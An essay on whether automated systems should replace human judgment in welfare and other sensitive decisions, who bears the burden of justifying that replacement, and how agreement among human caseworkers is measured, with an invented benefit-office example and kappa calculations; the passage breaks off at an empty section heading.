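# Should Automated Decisions Replace Human Judgment Where the System Cannot Match Verdicts That People Agree On?

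## What it means to replace a human judgment with an automated decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that an official, teacher, doctor or judge would otherwise make. Public agencies wrote eligibility rules into ordinary computer programs long before they trained models on data. Its range has since grown. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) lists unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits among the work that US state governments process with AI. Much of this work ends in a verdict, a judgment about whether a case meets a standard, such as whether a post breaks a rule or whether a claimant had good reason for missing an appointment.

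In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) ask whether it is morally justifiable to use an automated decision system at all. They separate this question of legitimacy from the more familiar one of whether a system treats different groups alike, and they put it first. In their example, equalizing a facial analysis program's error rates across racial groups does not answer people who object to the program as an instrument of oppression.

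### Replacement and advisory use

A system replaces human judgment when its output takes effect without a person judging the case. In advisory use, a person sees the output and then decides. In *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) point out that an algorithm "decides" only in the sense that it chooses a category. The consequential decision comes afterwards, for example when a doctor reads the label "malignant tumour" and orders further screening.

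New Zealand now has examples of both advisory use and replacement. The Accident Compensation Corporation, the state accident insurer, runs a model over medical notes, scans, letters and transcripts of check-in calls to find people whose weekly compensation might be suspended. Staff then review the claims it flags, which numbered 2,117 between June and late November 2026, according to Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*. Although its role is advisory, the tool has helped drive a sharp rise in suspensions. Parliament went further for welfare benefits in May 2026, with a law that lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an electronic system to "make any decision" under specified provisions, with safeguards, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026). The ministry says this will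 not involve generative AI like ChatGPT, but software that only applies benefit rules can still replace a person.

Elsewhere, officials say that AI will only advise. In July 2026, officials of the US Department of Veterans Affairs said that AI would not replace the people who process claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). The Maxim Institute, a conservative New Zealand think tank, recommends that AI augment human judgment in decisions that affect rights. PSA's *Government Cuts* (2026), a union's press release against the new benefits law, quotes this recommendation with approval. Keeping a person in the process preserves human judgment only if that person examines the case. If a clerk confirms each output without opening the file, the system has replaced human judgment in that office, even though a person formally approves the decision.

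Automation can also replace human judgment in a single step of a decision that people otherwise make. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who repeatedly fail to meet the conditions of their income support. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations lists missing an appointment as one such failure. At the last stage, an official judged whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official rejected the excuse and recorded the failure, the computer system cancelled the payment. This followed the law until April 2022, because the law said that the official "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so somebody had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for instance when a job seeker had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The agencies running the framework did not change the software.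 The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the resulting cancellations were unlawful and affected 964 people.

An official had taken part in each of those cases, but nobody had judged the question Parliament had added. A person can be involved in a case without making every judgment in it, so we have to check each verdict to tell whether a system has replaced people. In August 2026 the department's head, Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that such cancellations would not resume until the department had safeguards in place, and pointed to a government commitment to human involvement in key parts of the process. Two other kinds of decision resumed on 26 October 2026, and DEWR expects the rest to follow in early 2027.

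### Sensitive settings

A setting is sensitive when a wrong decision can deprive someone of liberty, income, health, schooling, housing or standing, and is hard to undo. Scantamburlo and colleagues start with custody, sentencing and parole, then extend their concern to education, housing, welfare, credit and insurance. They argue that regulators should scrutinize systems that can damage people's rights much more closely than systems that process objects. They also note that someone who applies for a mortgage usually chooses to deal with the lender, while a family in the child-protection system has little or no choice.

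Barocas and colleagues observe that a US cardholder's liability for card fraud is capped at $50 under certain conditions, so the bank bears most of the cost of a detection mistake and can choose its model on cost alone. But when a benefit is cancelled by mistake, the recipient bears the cost. Australia's ordinary JobSeeker Payment was at most A$836.50 a fortnight in 2025, when one estimate put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. After a cancellation, the job seeker had to wait four weeks and apply again. DEWR planned to start inviting compensation claims in October 2026, more than two years after it paused the cancellations and too late to help anyone pay rent due in 2022.

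Sensitive settings can also involve millions of people. About 36 million Americans receive food assistance, and Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that states including Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses cases and flags possible problems. Under a recent federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of the benefits. The national rate, which includes underpayments and consists largely of honest mistakes, was 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025. A stricter check can save a state money, but a household flagged by mistake may have to wait for food assistance.

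### Three forms of automation

Barocas and colleagues distinguish three ways in which software can take over decisions, because each goes wrong in its own manner.

Coding existing rules is the simplest form of automation. Programmers translate a policy that people have already written into software, as when a benefits agency automates its eligibility test or an employer's program rejects applicants who lack a required qualification. Such software applies the rule the same way every time. It also repeats the programmers' mistakes and the choices they made where the policy was vague, and it has no field for facts that nobody foresaw. In one American system for allotting home care, a form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. The software behind the Australian cancellations was also of this kind, and it kept applying a rule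 that Parliament had repealed.

Where people have relied on informal judgment, developers can automate the decision by imitation. They collect past cases together with the verdicts that people gave, and a learning algorithm searches for a function that produces the same verdicts from the same inputs. In essay grading, the standard example, a program learns from essays that teachers have marked and then marks new ones. Engineers had earlier tried to write out experts' reasoning as explicit steps, in what they called expert systems, and failed partly because people cannot always explain how they judge. Imitation requires only examples of their judgments, and it can remove some of the inconsistency between teachers.

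Prediction, which Barocas and colleagues call predictive optimization, starts with developers choosing an outcome they can observe later, such as whether a borrower repays. They look for patterns in past data that predict this outcome and base decisions on the prediction. Officials need not have ever made decisions this way before. The usual problem is that the predicted outcome differs from what the decision maker wants. For example, a college that admits the applicants it expects to earn the highest grades ignores everything else it wants in its students.

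### Why imitation is the hard case

How to show that software got a case wrong depends on how the software decides. If it applies coded rules, an auditor can compare the program with the text of the statute, much as the Australian Ombudsman did. If it makes predictions, later facts can reveal its errors, just as a biopsy can show that three confident radiologists were wrong about whether a tumour is malignant. Diagnosing the tumour is an outcome-settled task, meaning that a later fact makes an answer correct. Software that imitates human judgment typically serves a verdict-settled task, such as deciding whether an excuse was reasonable, where competent human judgment makes an answer correct and no laboratory test can check it.

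British officials face such a task when they decide whether to cut a Universal Credit payment because a claimant has failed to meet a requirement. *ADM Chapter K2*, their guidance, notes that legislation does not define "good reason". It tells them to ask what would probably have caused a reasonable person to act as the claimant did, and it avoids a fixed list of excuses so that they can weigh the facts. In two of its examples, a claimant loses track of an appointment. Jeremy mixed up his dates around a bank holiday. He had attended fortnightly on a Wednesday morning for months and nothing in his file suggested any unusual difficulty, so the official finds no good reason. Ada, who had always kept her appointments before, forgot because her electricity supplier was about to cut her off, her former husband had stopped paying maintenance, and she was rushing about trying to borrow money with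 three young children to provide for. The official finds that she had good reason. A rule that treated all forgetting alike would get one of these cases wrong.

The only reason to think a program that imitates caseworkers on such a question is right is that it agrees with good caseworkers. If it contradicts a verdict that all of them would reach, its owner cannot reply that later events will prove it right. Failures of imitation are also hard to see. Barocas and colleagues conclude that these systems can be both too similar to human decision makers and too different from them. A system can reproduce the bad habits in old verdicts while appearing objective, and it can reach the usual verdicts by an unusual method. For example, an essay grader that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may agree with teachers fairly often without checking an essay's logic or facts, because better writers tend to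 use such words.

Many attempts to predict something that looks objective are also imitation, as Barocas and colleagues point out, because a person had to decide what counted as an instance of it. A model that predicts arrests, for example, predicts in part whom officers choose to arrest. The same test applies to a large language model, even if it was never trained on the agency's past decisions. An agency could give the model the guidance and a claimant's letter and ask whether the claimant had good reason. Its answer would be correct only if competent people would judge the same way.

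### The two claims

On one view, replacing human judgment is a privilege, so whoever wants to do it bears the burden of justification and must show that the practice is acceptable before it starts. Barocas and colleagues similarly say that decision makers in consequential applications must be able to justify their schemes affirmatively.

The other claim is that a system should not replace competent people if it fails to match the verdicts they agree on. A system matches those verdicts when it reaches them on cases it was not trained on, including cases from the place where it will be used. This claim is a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which an institution declines to deploy a system or withdraws it.

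Someone could accept the burden of justification but reject the stopping rule, on the ground that lower costs, faster payments or a good appeals process can justify a system that sometimes contradicts verdicts everyone agrees on. Someone could also treat the stopping rule as sufficient and require no further justification once a system passes. The rule does not cover advisory use or set a standard for cases on which competent people disagree. An office might try to satisfy it by handing back, which means letting the system decide some cases and send the rest to a person. The rule also needs a numerical threshold for "fails", because one contradicted verdict in ten thousand hardly looks like failure, while one in three plainly does.

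### An invented benefit office

An invented benefit office cuts payments when claimants miss an appointment without good reason. Three of its caseworkers form a panel, a group of competent people who judge the same cases independently so that the office can measure how often they agree. They read the files of 1,000 past cases and decide whether each claimant had good reason. Each caseworker finds good reason in 600 cases, though not the same 600. All three find it in 450 cases and all three find none in 250, which makes 700 agreed verdicts. The other 300 are split cases, in which two caseworkers disagree with the third.

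The office then runs a system on the same files, none of which its developers had used in training.

| What the caseworkers found | Cases | System gives the same verdict | System gives the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three: good reason | 450 | 422 | 28 |
| All three: no good reason | 250 | 243 | 7 |
| Split (system compared with the majority) | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 905 | 95 |

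A vendor could truthfully advertise 90.5 percent agreement, a raw figure not corrected for chance. It combines 95 percent agreement on the agreed verdicts (665 of 700) with 80 percent on the split cases (240 of 300). It is also slightly higher than the staff's average. Every split case has exactly one dissenter, so each caseworker departs from the majority 100 times on average and sides with it in 90 percent of all cases. However, the caseworkers depart from the majority only in split cases, while the system also contradicts 35 of the agreed verdicts. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since a verdict counts as agreed only if no panel member dissents. A fourth caseworker would probably contradict some of the 700 as well, and the office would need to know how many before it called the system worse than its staff.

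Each of the 35 contradicted verdicts is a miss. In 28 of them, the system penalises someone whom all three caseworkers would excuse, such as a person in Ada's position whose electricity is about to be cut off. In the other 7, it excuses someone whom all three would penalise. If the office handles 40,000 such cases a year, and they resemble the sample, about 1,120 people a year lose money because of a verdict that none of the three caseworkers would have given.

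## Who has to justify the replacement

Calling the replacement of human judgment a privilege means that whoever wants to replace it has to justify doing so. If an office cannot justify letting software judge claimants' excuses, caseworkers keep judging them, and claimants do not have to prove that the software would harm them.

### What "privilege" means here

A privilege in this sense is a permission that someone can refuse, attach conditions to and take back. A driving licence is an example, because applicants have to pass a test before they drive alone, and a court can later take the licence away. People with a right, such as the right to publish a newspaper, need not explain why they want to use it, and anyone who wants to stop them has to supply the reasons. If agencies had a right to automate, claimants would have to show harm before anyone could make an agency stop.

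The permission can be legal or moral. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development now has legal permission to automate benefit decisions, but it may still be unable to justify a particular system to the people whose payments depend on it. Because the permission can be revoked, the justification has to remain true, so an office that changes its software or applies it to a new group of claimants has to justify the system again.

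Lawyers also know the word "privilege" from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who used it in 1913 to mean a liberty. In his scheme, one person has a privilege towards another to do something exactly when she owes the other no duty not to do it. A homeowner has a privilege to paint her door green because she owes her neighbours no duty to leave it alone. An agency with a Hohfeldian privilege to automate would therefore wrong nobody by switching the system on, with or without reasons. This is nearly the opposite of the claim about automation, whose supporters hold that agencies start without that liberty and acquire it only by giving an adequate justification.

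Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* defines the term as "the unearned ability to bypass AI" and receive personal treatment from human beings. Some US child-welfare systems flag poor families who seek mental health care through Medicaid, the public insurance programme, while families who pay private therapists for the same conditions never enter the data. Wealthy litigants hire lawyers, while others make do with legal software. Lévesque notes that automation can also be an advantage, as with automated border lanes, which began as a perk for elite frequent fliers. In her account, powerful people can choose systems that help them and avoid those that harm them.

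### The argument in outline

The case for putting the burden on the deployer has four premises:

- Deciding about people in a sensitive setting is an exercise of power over them, and such power needs justification.
- Replacing the human decision maker removes protections, such as the chance to hear reasons, present new facts and find someone who answers for the decision.
- A single system repeats its mistakes across everyone it judges.
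- Those people did not choose the system and usually cannot avoid it.

If all this is true, whoever wants to use the system should show, before deploying it, that its use is acceptable anyway. This argument does not assume that machines judge worse than people. Critics have disputed every step of it.

### Power over people

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas and colleagues observe that private firms, like governments, exercise power over people when they make decisions about them. They argue that respect for the people affected requires decision makers to justify high-stakes decisions. A coach who picked a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers could apply the rule with perfect consistency and still be unable to justify it, because sneaker colour does not help anyone win races.

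How much justification a decision needs depends on the setting. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) sets a higher bar for governments than for firms, for severe consequences than for mild ones, and for burdens such as pretrial detention than for opportunities such as a university place. It also sets a higher bar when people cannot apply elsewhere. A government agency's decision to cut someone's income support meets every condition for the higher bar, while a travel agency that uses predictions to target holiday advertisements has little to justify.

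However, a caseworker who cuts the payment exercises the same power. If power over claimants needs justification, so does the current use of caseworkers, and the premise gives no reason to demand more of software. Offices have partly justified their power through statutes, training, supervision and appeals, though some have done so badly. To show that replacement needs additional justification, the argument must identify a relevant difference between a caseworker's decision and a system's.

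In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that the distinction between human and machine decisions matters much. Engineers choose the type of model, people select and label the training data, and staff maintain the system once it runs, so strictly speaking, no decision is purely automated. Huq concludes that a demand for a human decision can only be about timing, meaning that a person must judge the case after the machine has classified it. Replacement differs from advisory use because it removes that later judgment. The engineer who trained a model two years ago knew nothing about Ada, the claimant in the British guidance who forgot her appointment during a money crisis. But Huq is right that somebody has to explain why the timing matters.

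### What a person in the process can do

One explanation is that a person who judges the case can respond to what the claimant says. Barocas and colleagues point out that most high-stakes decisions come from bureaucracies, which developed protections because individual officials can be inconsistent and prejudiced. These protections require officials to give reasons, use the right information and let people challenge the result. Institutions demand reasons because nobody can see into an official's head, so an office that automates its work cannot drop that demand on the grounds that human minds are black boxes too.

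An applicant who spots an error in her credit file can point it out to a loan officer, but an automated application may give her no way to mention it. She may also struggle to find anyone who will answer for the result, since nobody seems to have made the decision. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026), which is mainly about the military, argues that people, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility. It adds that appointing a human overseer achieves little if that person lacks the knowledge or time to intervene.

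Huq discusses a case that the data scientist Cathy O'Neil publicized. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one person took the trouble to look into it.

Huq nevertheless rejects a general right to a human decision, mainly because human reviewers add mistakes. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which had worked like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then increased sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Researchers have also found that when probation officers overrode a risk tool, predictions of reoffending became less accurate. Huq argues that limiting review to people who appeal would not solve the problem, because money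 and education are probably better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case are.

Huq also questions whether human decisions treat people with more dignity. An official in a crowded welfare office may judge someone in minutes and may dislike them, and some claimants might find a machine less humiliating. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese builds on Huq's argument. He thinks governments owe people a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He wants critics to compare software with real offices, including those that keep people waiting for years.

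This is a good case against assuming that human decisions are better, but a weaker one against requiring the office that replaces them with an automated system to justify the change. Coglianese expects governments to test and validate their tools, especially before using them in consequential ways, and to audit them repeatedly afterwards. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that avoids flawed training data and respects due process, privacy and equality. Somebody has to show that a system fits that description, and the office that runs it is much better placed to do so than a claimant.

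Much of Huq's evidence also comes from tasks where a later outcome shows whether a judgment was right. Researchers could count the probation officers' mistakes because they could find out who reoffended. If a reviewer reverses the system's verdict on Ada, only other competent people can say whether the reviewer corrected a mistake or made one. In work published in 2020, Huq writes that machine decisions are "not presently appropriate for decisions with ethical or normative components". A current language model can discuss Ada's excuse fluently, so excluding machines from such decisions now has to be justified by how well they do the task, rather than by their being unable to attempt it.

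Huq also argues that if the law lists every relevant fact in advance, as a speed limit does, a claimant loses nothing when she cannot present others. He suspects that even open standards turn into fixed sub-rules once officials have applied them thousands of times. This may be true of some offices, although British officials who follow the guidance on good reason have no fixed list. An office that believes its caseworkers rely on only a dozen facts can test this on past files before it stops listening to claimants.

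### One mistake, many people

One automated system can replace thousands of caseworkers, so a flaw in it can affect far more people than one caseworker's bad habit. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) ask when arbitrary decisions wrong the people they affect. A decision can be arbitrary because officials apply the rules inconsistently, or because the rule has no good reason behind it, even if they apply it consistently. In a conference abstract of the same title, Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misclassifies, and that the moral problem arises when many places use the same algorithm, or algorithms built on the same data. If one employer rejects an applicant for a silly reason, the applicant can try another, but that doesn't help if all the employers use the same screening program.

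Cen and Raghavan (2022) similarly observe in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that human recruiters make varied mistakes, so a résumé that one dislikes may appeal to another, but a popular algorithm that underrates someone can do so repeatedly.

When the same errors recur, the harm falls on fewer people, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose that 1,000 claimants each miss one appointment a year for a good reason, four years in a row, and that caseworkers wrongly reject 5 percent of these excuses at random. Over the four years they impose about 200 wrong penalties, spread across roughly 185 people, and almost certainly nobody loses money every year. If a system instead cannot recognize one kind of valid excuse and rejects the excuses of the same 50 people each year, it also imposes 200 wrong penalties, but all of them fall on those 50 people. Real caseworkers probably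 fall between these extremes, because they share training and prejudices.

Uniformity has advantages too. If two claimants offer the same excuse but get different verdicts because different people decided their claims, the one who loses money has a fair complaint. A single system removes that complaint. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that any comparison of machines with people should include how easily institutions can trace failures and how much each can improve. Software may do well on both counts, since one repair can correct every later decision.

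A system's faults can be repaired only if somebody notices them. Barocas and colleagues recall that British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over twenty years on the basis of flawed software. Cen and Raghavan describe how a fault can also prevent its own detection. If many welfare agencies use an algorithm that mistakes certain honest claimants for likely fraudsters, they will keep refusing those people. Later algorithms then learn from the claimants whom the agencies accepted, so the new data do not reveal the error. A deployer who cites easy repair as an advantage should therefore have to show how it would detect faults.

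### People who did not choose the system

Private organizations can leave people as little choice as a court or a benefit office does. Wang and colleagues point out that university applicants usually have no alternative to standardized tests such as the SAT, which private companies run.

Claimants never chose their caseworkers either, so lack of choice alone does not distinguish software from staff. It still matters, because if claimants could freely choose between a caseworker and a system, their consent might excuse the office from justifying the loss of protections and the risk of repeated mistakes. Without that choice, the office needs another justification for both.

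Coglianese thinks that many people would choose software if they could, and mentions eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each of 777 people in the United States to one of four hypothetical decisions and asked how acceptable it would be for people, and for an automated system, to make it. The table gives the share who found each decision-maker at least somewhat acceptable.

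| Decision | Human decision acceptable | Automated decision acceptable | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job screening | 75.8% | 44.3% | Significant, large |
| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% | Significant, large |
| Length of prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% | Significant, small |
| Medical insurance premium | 49% | 48% | Not significant |

Participants who favoured human decisions often said that people can consider more than the numbers. One mentioned young adults, immigrants and gig workers, who may lack a long credit history but still be able to repay a mortgage. Others worried that moods, prejudices and sales quotas would influence employees' decisions, and trusted software to leave emotion out. When Bosri and colleagues made participants trade accuracy against equal treatment in an automated system, between 68 and 80 percent chose the options that favoured accuracy,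 even when these involved moderate or strong bias. But the bias in the hiring example favoured brunettes, and people might answer differently if it favoured a race.

Fewer than half of the participants accepted automated hiring or lending, so an employer or a bank cannot assume that applicants would agree to it. The results do not show whether people or software make better decisions, because participants rated hypothetical cases and nobody checked any decision against the right answer. Preferences can also change, and Huq suspects that what seems dehumanizing today will seem ordinary to the next generation. Even if nine claimants in ten preferred software, the office would still have to justify the replacement to the tenth, and to anyone whose payment it wrongly stopped.

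### Predictive systems as illegitimate by default

Wang and colleagues place the burden of justification on developers of predictive optimization, the form of automation that makes decisions about people by predicting their future. They state on their project page that any such application is illegitimate unless its developer justifies how it avoids a set of recurring flaws.

To test this, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They narrowed these to eight that were consequential, widely used and well documented. Among them are COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and the screening tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. They checked each system for seven flaws:

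- A good prediction can lead to a bad decision. If a court sets higher bail because a model predicts reoffending, the higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely.
- Developers predict a stand-in for what they care about. Optum's ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care, predicted healthcare costs in place of healthcare needs, although patients with poor access to care may cost little and need a lot.
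- The training data differ from the place of use. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, which leads courts to detain too many people.
- People's futures are hard to predict. Epic, a US health technology company, claimed that its sepsis model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A 2021 study measured 0.63.
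- Groups cannot receive equal treatment in every sense at once. If reoffending is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model whose risk scores mean the same thing for both will wrongly flag their members at different rates.
- Proper appeals eat up the savings. A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and gave them no effective way to object, and the scandal brought down the government.
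- People adapt to the measure. A proposed formula for allocating donor kidneys favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant, which gave younger patients less reason to look after their kidneys.

Wang and colleagues examined eight systems for seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They trace the flaws to the ordinary steps of building and using a predictive model, so they expect new systems to have them too. They write that, until now, civil society has had to show that such systems are harmful. They propose that developers should instead have to answer a rubric of 27 questions, and should not go ahead without satisfactory answers.

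The researchers' evidence is uneven. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, all seven entries rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which they attribute to secretive developers and a lack of published research. They also chose the eight systems partly for being consequential, so the results cannot show how common the flaws are among predictive systems in general. The default about who must justify the replacement depends more on the explanation of why the flaws recur than on how many were found.

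The argument also does not extend to systems that imitate human verdicts. Wang and colleagues place automated essay grading outside their category because it does not predict a future event. Some of the flaws carry over anyway. A grader may be used on pupils unlike those it was trained on, pupils can learn to write what it rewards, and proper appeals against it cost money. But it cannot get a future event wrong, and it relies on recorded verdicts, which may be good or bad, rather than on something like the healthcare costs that ImpactPro used. For a system that imitates caseworkers, the demand for justification therefore has to rest mainly on the lost protections, the repeated mistakes and the lack of choice.

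### The right to be an exception

A system can be acceptable on the whole and still be wrong for a particular person. Cen and Raghavan argue that people have a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. Every such rule fits some people badly, and nobody can list them in advance, because anyone who could would correct the rule. A decision maker should therefore not presume that a rule fits a particular person, no matter how accurate the rule is on average. Before using the rule to inflict harm, the decision maker must take care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception, and must take more care when the harm is more serious.

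They propose examining the harm the decision could do, how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account (individualization), and uncertainty, which more information can reduce but never eliminate. In their extreme example, officials must decide at a child's birth whether to confine it for life because it may one day commit murder. Even with every fact available at the time, too much would remain unknowable to justify the confinement.

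A decision maker can violate this right without making a mistake. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would get some sentences right, but the method would still be unacceptable. A careful decision maker can also respect the right and still get a case wrong. The right doesn't let people escape a decision they dislike just by claiming to be an exception. Cen and Raghavan want the decision maker to justify the rule before using it, and people to be able to contest it afterwards.

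Cen and Raghavan illustrate the present burden of justification with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after consulting a risk score. The scoring method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, partly because Loomis could have denied or explained the information that went into his report. Cen and Raghavan object that Loomis was left to check a system he could not inspect, while the tool's average accuracy counted in its favour.

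In the invented benefit office, the system matches 95 percent of the agreed verdicts, but Ada cannot tell from this average whether she is among the 28 people it wrongly penalised. The office could hand uncertain cases back to people, but this would help people like Ada only if the system marked their cases as uncertain.

Huq replies that human judgment relies on generalizations too, and that developers can give a machine detailed facts about an individual. Cen and Raghavan accept that people also reason from averages, but they argue that data-driven rules differ because institutions can apply them faster and more often, and because their exceptions are harder to foresee, as a tiny change to the input can sometimes reverse the output. These differences justify extra care with software, but they don't justify trusting a caseworker who has stopped reading the files.

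### People whom human decisions fail

Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, rejects a default against automation. She criticises a proposal to make AI systems unlawful by default, and argues that lawmakers judge machines' failures in absolute terms while ignoring the failures of the people the machines would replace. She blames this double standard partly on people's tendency to favour whatever is already in place, fear losses more than they value gains, distrust what seems artificial and overestimate their own performance. Lobel would sometimes even require automation. In commercial aviation, for example, planes may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

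A default against change can hurt people. Suppose that the caseworkers in the invented office, tired and working alone, each year penalise 2,000 claimants whom a careful panel would unanimously excuse. The system would wrongly penalise about 1,120. Each year the office waits for better evidence, about 880 more people lose money they should have kept. Newspapers will not report these losses, because they look routine.

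But an office with these figures has already met much of its burden. Lobel's own duty to automate applies where the technology outperforms people, and someone has to show that it does. Regulators did not let pilots hand over the controls in close airspace on the basis of a manufacturer's claims alone. Her disagreement with Wang and colleagues is therefore about what should happen while the evidence is missing.

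The argument for waiting is that the delay can be short and the office can stop most of the damage it does. Staff can run a system on past files, or alongside the caseworkers, without letting its output affect anyone. If it does well, the office can switch it on the following month. A wrongly cancelled payment is harder to put right, and some Australians are still waiting for compensation. This argument is weaker when human decisions are also doing serious and irreversible harm. If an office knows that its caseworkers wrongly cut off thousands of people, it should have to justify keeping them as well as replacing them. Wang and colleagues allow for this when they say that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, fails to fix its flaws or causes other serious harm.

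Lobel's objection therefore limits the burden without removing it. The office that proposes the replacement holds the files, the software and the test results, so it should produce the comparison and count its own staff's errors as carefully as the machine's. For missed appointments, it cannot count either kind of error until it finds verdicts that competent people agree on.

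## What counts as a verdict that people agree on

In the invented example, the benefit office's count of 700 agreed verdicts depends partly on how it set up its panel. The office would have got a different count if it had used ten caseworkers instead of three, or if the three had discussed the files with each other.

### The definition

An agreed verdict has to be both unanimous and independent, which means that nobody sees a colleague's answer, a machine's suggestion or the original decision before answering. The panel's members must also answer the same question from the same file. In 1974, federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same defendants on paper to find out how much their sentences would differ. The organizers did not send a file to any judge who had sentenced that defendant in real life (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*).

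Some of those judges replied that they needed more information, and the researchers left them out of the count. A benefit office should instead treat such a case as split, because a caseworker who cannot decide has not reached the same verdict as the others.

If a verdict is a matter of degree, the office also has to decide how close two answers must be to count as the same. Swiss disability insurers ask psychiatrists what percentage of a job a claimant can still do. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey in which three quarters of psychiatrists would tolerate a gap of at most 25 percentage points between two experts' estimates, while three quarters of lawyers, judges and insurers set the limit at 20.

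### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which everyone agrees, which is 70 percent in the benefit office. Researchers more commonly report the rate at which two members agree, averaged over all pairs. Three caseworkers form three pairs. All three pairs match in the 700 agreed cases and one matches in each of the 300 split cases, so average pairwise agreement is (700 + 300/3) / 1,000, or 0.80.

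Some of that agreement would occur even if nobody read the files. Each caseworker finds good reason in 60 percent of cases. Two people who gave that answer at random 60 percent of the time would both say "good reason" in 36 percent of cases and both say "no good reason" in 16 percent, so they would agree in 52 percent. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far the panel gets from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

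κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Cohen's formula is for two people. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels and gives the same 0.58 here. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) sets out a widely used scale on which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". These labels are conventions and don't reflect how serious a mistake would be.

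Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which here is 1 − 0.20 / 0.48, or about 0.58 again. Alpha is more useful when some members skipped some cases. It can also treat a gap of 90 points between two disability ratings as worse than a gap of 10.

### When nearly every case has the same answer

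Suppose a second office has more sympathetic caseworkers, or more deserving claimants, and each of its three caseworkers finds good reason in 950 of 1,000 cases. The table compares the two offices and includes AC1, an alternative to kappa that the statistician Kilem Gwet designed for lopsided data like these.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| All three find good reason | 450 | 870 |
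| All three find no good reason | 250 | 10 |
| Split | 300 | 120 |
| Average pairwise agreement | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement, as kappa defines it | 0.52 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| AC1 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The second office's caseworkers agree more often, yet their kappa is much lower, because chance alone would produce 90.5 percent agreement. This effect can be even stronger in real data. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked a program's analysis of social media posts about AI harms and found most of its output correct. On some tasks, one of them gave the same answer every time, which makes observed agreement equal to chance agreement, so kappa was 0.000.

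Statisticians disagree about whether to use kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes chance agreement; it is derived from a model of how people would have answered without the agreement of interest, so replacing kappa with AC1 changes the question. In *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026), the statisticians Auerbach and Sobel reject kappa for public institutions. They see no reason to compare officials' verdicts with independent ones, because officials who read the same file respond to the same facts and would hardly ever reach their verdicts independently. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes researchers who defend kappa, replying that high reliability is hard to achieve when the subjects are very alike.

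The second office's low kappa does point to a real problem. For 130 of the claimants, at least one caseworker would impose a penalty, but all three would do so for only 10 of them. Whether someone in this group loses money depends mostly on which caseworker handles the case, and neither the 92 percent nor the AC1 of 0.91 shows this. An office should therefore publish the number of agreed verdicts of each kind alongside any summary figure.

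### Luck and the size of the panel

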